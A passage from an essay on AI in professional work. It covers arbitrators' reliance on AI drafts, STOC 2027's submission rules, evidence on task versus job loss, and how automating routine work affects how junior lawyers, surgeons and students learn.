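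The American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026) reports that arbitration professionals who regularly use AI trust it much more than those who don't. They may have come to trust it through use, or they may use it because they already trusted it.

Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* describes a Canadian decision, apparently the first of its kind, that set aside an arbitrator's award for relying too much on AI. It raises the questions of how much reliance is too much and how anyone could tell when the award contains no obvious mistakes. A court would need evidence beyond the arbitrator's signature, such as notes or the changes between drafts, or it could question the arbitrator about the reasoning.

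Theoretical computer scientists have chosen something like that last method. The programme committee of STOC 2027, a leading conference in the field, writes in *Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors and reviewers may use AI, but each paper needs a video in which an author explains the work, and nobody may submit more than five papers. The conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November, about twice the usual number.

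Under the rule, a person must be able to explain the proof but need not have found it. Someone could study a machine's proof for a week and pass without having exercised any judgement in finding it. That may be enough for mathematics, since a proof's correctness doesn't depend on what its author understands. But a judge who could fluently explain a sentence chosen by a program would still not have decided whether the bookkeeper deserved it.

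### Lost tasks and lost jobs

A job consists of many tasks, and automating some of them does not necessarily eliminate the job. If software cuts the time lawyers spend on each case by 40 per cent, a firm with a fixed number of cases needs 40 per cent fewer lawyers. But if lower prices bring in two-thirds more cases, the firm needs as many lawyers as before. Radiology is the usual example. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. American hospitals still had a shortage of radiologists in 2025, when Hinton said he had been speaking only about reading images and had been wrong about the timing.

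The labour figures for 2026 are more consistent with workers losing tasks to automation than with mass unemployment. *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (HRD America, December 2026) puts American unemployment at 4.0 per cent, though hiring had stalled. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026 that companies blamed on AI. That is about 5,000 a month, while American employers typically lay off more than a million people a month. The count may overstate AI's effect, because some companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or understate it, because companies don't announce decisions not to hire.

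Call centres show how slowly a job can disappear even when machines can do much of it. Frey and Osborne estimated a 99 per cent chance that telemarketers' work could be automated. Thirteen years later, the data firm Revelio Labs found in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that employment was 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. In the middle-income countries it studied, half of the workers who moved on found other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay, a loss that a count of jobs would miss.

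### How juniors learn

The doctors who check Doctronic's renewals and the arbitrators who sign AI drafts learned their professions before such programs existed. They learned partly by doing routine work, which employers now give to machines first.

There are signs that young workers are already losing work to AI. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used American payroll records and found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed work, while older colleagues' employment held steady. Higher interest rates and earlier over-hiring by technology firms may explain part of the fall. In mathematics, the evidence so far concerns expectations. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers for *Early Career Researcher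 Responses to AI in Math* (October 2026), and about 70 per cent said their chances of staying in the field had dropped over the previous couple of months.

Technology can deprive junior professionals of training even when they keep their jobs. Matthew Beane studied how surgeons learn to operate with robots. In open surgery, the senior surgeon needs an assistant, so the trainee spends hours working inside the patient. With a robot, the surgeon can do nearly everything alone, and Beane found that most trainees mainly watched. The few who became skilled had often practised in ways their hospitals did not officially approve.

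But routine work does not automatically teach judgement. In the comparisons between clinicians and formulas, experienced clinicians did no better than novices, probably because they seldom learned how their predictions turned out. A junior lawyer who reads 10,000 emails and never finds out which ones mattered may learn little from the work. AI could give trainees hundreds of realistic cases with immediate feedback, including rare ones they might not otherwise see for years.

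Whether new workers learn from using a program seems to depend on what it does for them. Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied customer support agents whose software suggested replies. New agents improved most, and they kept some of the improvement when the software broke down, so they had learned from it. But when Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave school pupils a chatbot for mathematics practice, the pupils solved 48 per cent more problems with it, then scored 17 per cent worse in an exam without it than pupils who had practised on their own. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. A program that proposes a sentence before a new judge has read the file is closer to the chatbot that gave answers. A court could have the judge write down a sentence before seeing the program's.

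Employers may have little reason to provide this training. Suppose, with invented figures, that a law firm pays a junior $80,000 a year and earns $90,000 from the junior's document review, so the training costs the firm nothing. If software then does the review for $5,000 and the junior's other work earns $30,000, keeping the junior costs $50,000 a year, and a rival can hire the trained lawyer later without sharing that cost. Every firm may want experienced lawyers in ten years and still find it cheaper to let others train them. The US federal government has long partly addressed this problem in medicine by paying teaching hospitals towards the cost of training doctors. Courts and law firms that expect people to check machines in 2040 may need a similar subsidy, or a licensing rule requiring new lawyers to handle a set number of cases without help.
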